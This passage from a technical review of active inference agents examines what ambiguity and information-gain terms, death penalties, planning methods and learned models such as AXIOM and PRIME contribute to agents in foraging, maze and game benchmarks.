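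The ambiguity term explains much of this, because it adds 0.693 nats for every square without food. The food sources are eight moves apart, and seven of those moves end on squares without food, so a trip adds about 4.9 nats. Arriving at the other source then reduces the total no more than staying would have. The term does not depend on how uncertain the agent is, so a source the agent has not seen for a hundred steps is worth no more than the one it is on.

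Replacing ambiguity with information gain would probably not make the agent travel either. The food at each source appears or disappears with probability 0.2 per step, so an agent that stays at a source gains 0.50 nats of information per step, or 4.0 nats over eight steps. A trip brings 0.69 nats on arrival and nothing on the way. The agent can keep learning by staying where it is, just as it could by watching a screen whose hidden colour keeps changing.

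The results also depend on the penalty for dying. The agent's specified preference gives starvation a probability of one in a million, which implies a penalty of 1,382 nats. The researchers used 100 because at the full penalty the agent became nearly deterministic and used even less of the grid. With no penalty and low precision, the agent rated near-starvation above being well fed, since each living step added to G and death stopped G from growing.

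This comparison tests the effect of the whole objective. Running the same agent without the ambiguity term would show how much that term contributes. Making more trips also doesn't make the rival a better forager, because the rival's goal is variety and the active inference agent can live much longer by staying put.

### Which part each comparison tests

Nuijten and colleagues compared planning methods in the Reactivity Maze, with agents that all had the same model and valued information. Replacing fixed plans with plans that depended on what the agent observed along the way raised the success rate from 61% to 94%.

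| Comparison | What differs between the agents |
|---|---|
| Sajid and colleagues, frozen lake | Model, choice rule and planning |
| Marković and colleagues, bandits | Choice rule |
| Champion and colleagues, shapes | Information term, with the wrong sign |
| Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, foraging | Whole objective |
| Nuijten and colleagues, Reactivity Maze | Planning method |

The clearest evidence that the information term helps comes from the grid worlds with unknown layouts, where it made up for the agents' lack of foresight. In DoorKey, removing the term did not change the success rate. Active inference agents have therefore gained most clearly from a good model and from contingent planning, which reinforcement learning agents can also have.

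### Agents that learn their own models

Recent work has turned to the harder problem of learning a good model instead of writing it by hand. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) returned to discrete states but let the agent build the hierarchy itself. The agent groups neighbouring parts of an image into blocks, gives each block a state, and then groups the blocks in the same way. Higher levels cover larger areas and longer stretches of time. The agent learned to play simple Atari-style games, but the researchers chose not to compare its performance with other methods, arguing that its objective is to explain its observations. They also wrote that its greater efficiency with data should be self-evident, but this claim needs a benchmark to support it.

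*AXIOM* (2025), from researchers at the company VERSES, compared its agent with deep reinforcement learning agents on simple games. The agent learns from raw pixels by describing the scene as objects that move and interact. Its model starts small and adds components when the existing ones no longer account for the agent's observations, much like Bayesian model expansion. The agent uses no neural networks and stores no past experience for retraining. Within a limit of 10,000 steps per game, it learned from less experience than the deep reinforcement learning agents, and it had about a tenth as many parameters as standard models.

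*AXIOM* shows that an agent built on Bayesian belief updating can learn its model from images and compete with neural networks. But the agent differs from deep reinforcement learning in its model, learning rule and objective, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The paper emphasises the agent's built-in assumptions about objects, which would also help an agent that sought only reward. Simple games made of moving objects suit those assumptions unusually well.

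*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) presents PRIME, a method that drops most of the loop and keeps only the novelty part of the information term. PRIME estimates novelty without learning a model of how the world changes. Preferences are flat, so they have no effect. The method also replaces information gain about states with a penalty for unpredictable transitions. When an agent can see the state directly, that gain equals the entropy of the state it predicts, so maximizing it would lead the agent to seek out random changes.

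De Vries has robots in mind in his 2026 engineering case for active inference. He argues that an agent with only one number for surprise can tell that it is uncertain but not what about, so it doesn't know which action would help. A full belief over states solves this, and the message passing that produces it can stop at any moment and still give a usable answer, which suits a robot with a deadline or a weak battery. He presents no benchmark comparisons. Earlier experiments used free energy to control the movement of the humanoid robots Nao and iCub and of TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. According to Champion and colleagues, those systems had one network, which predicted sensations, and none to predict the results of actions or score them. The experiments therefore tested action on present sensations, not the choice between plans.
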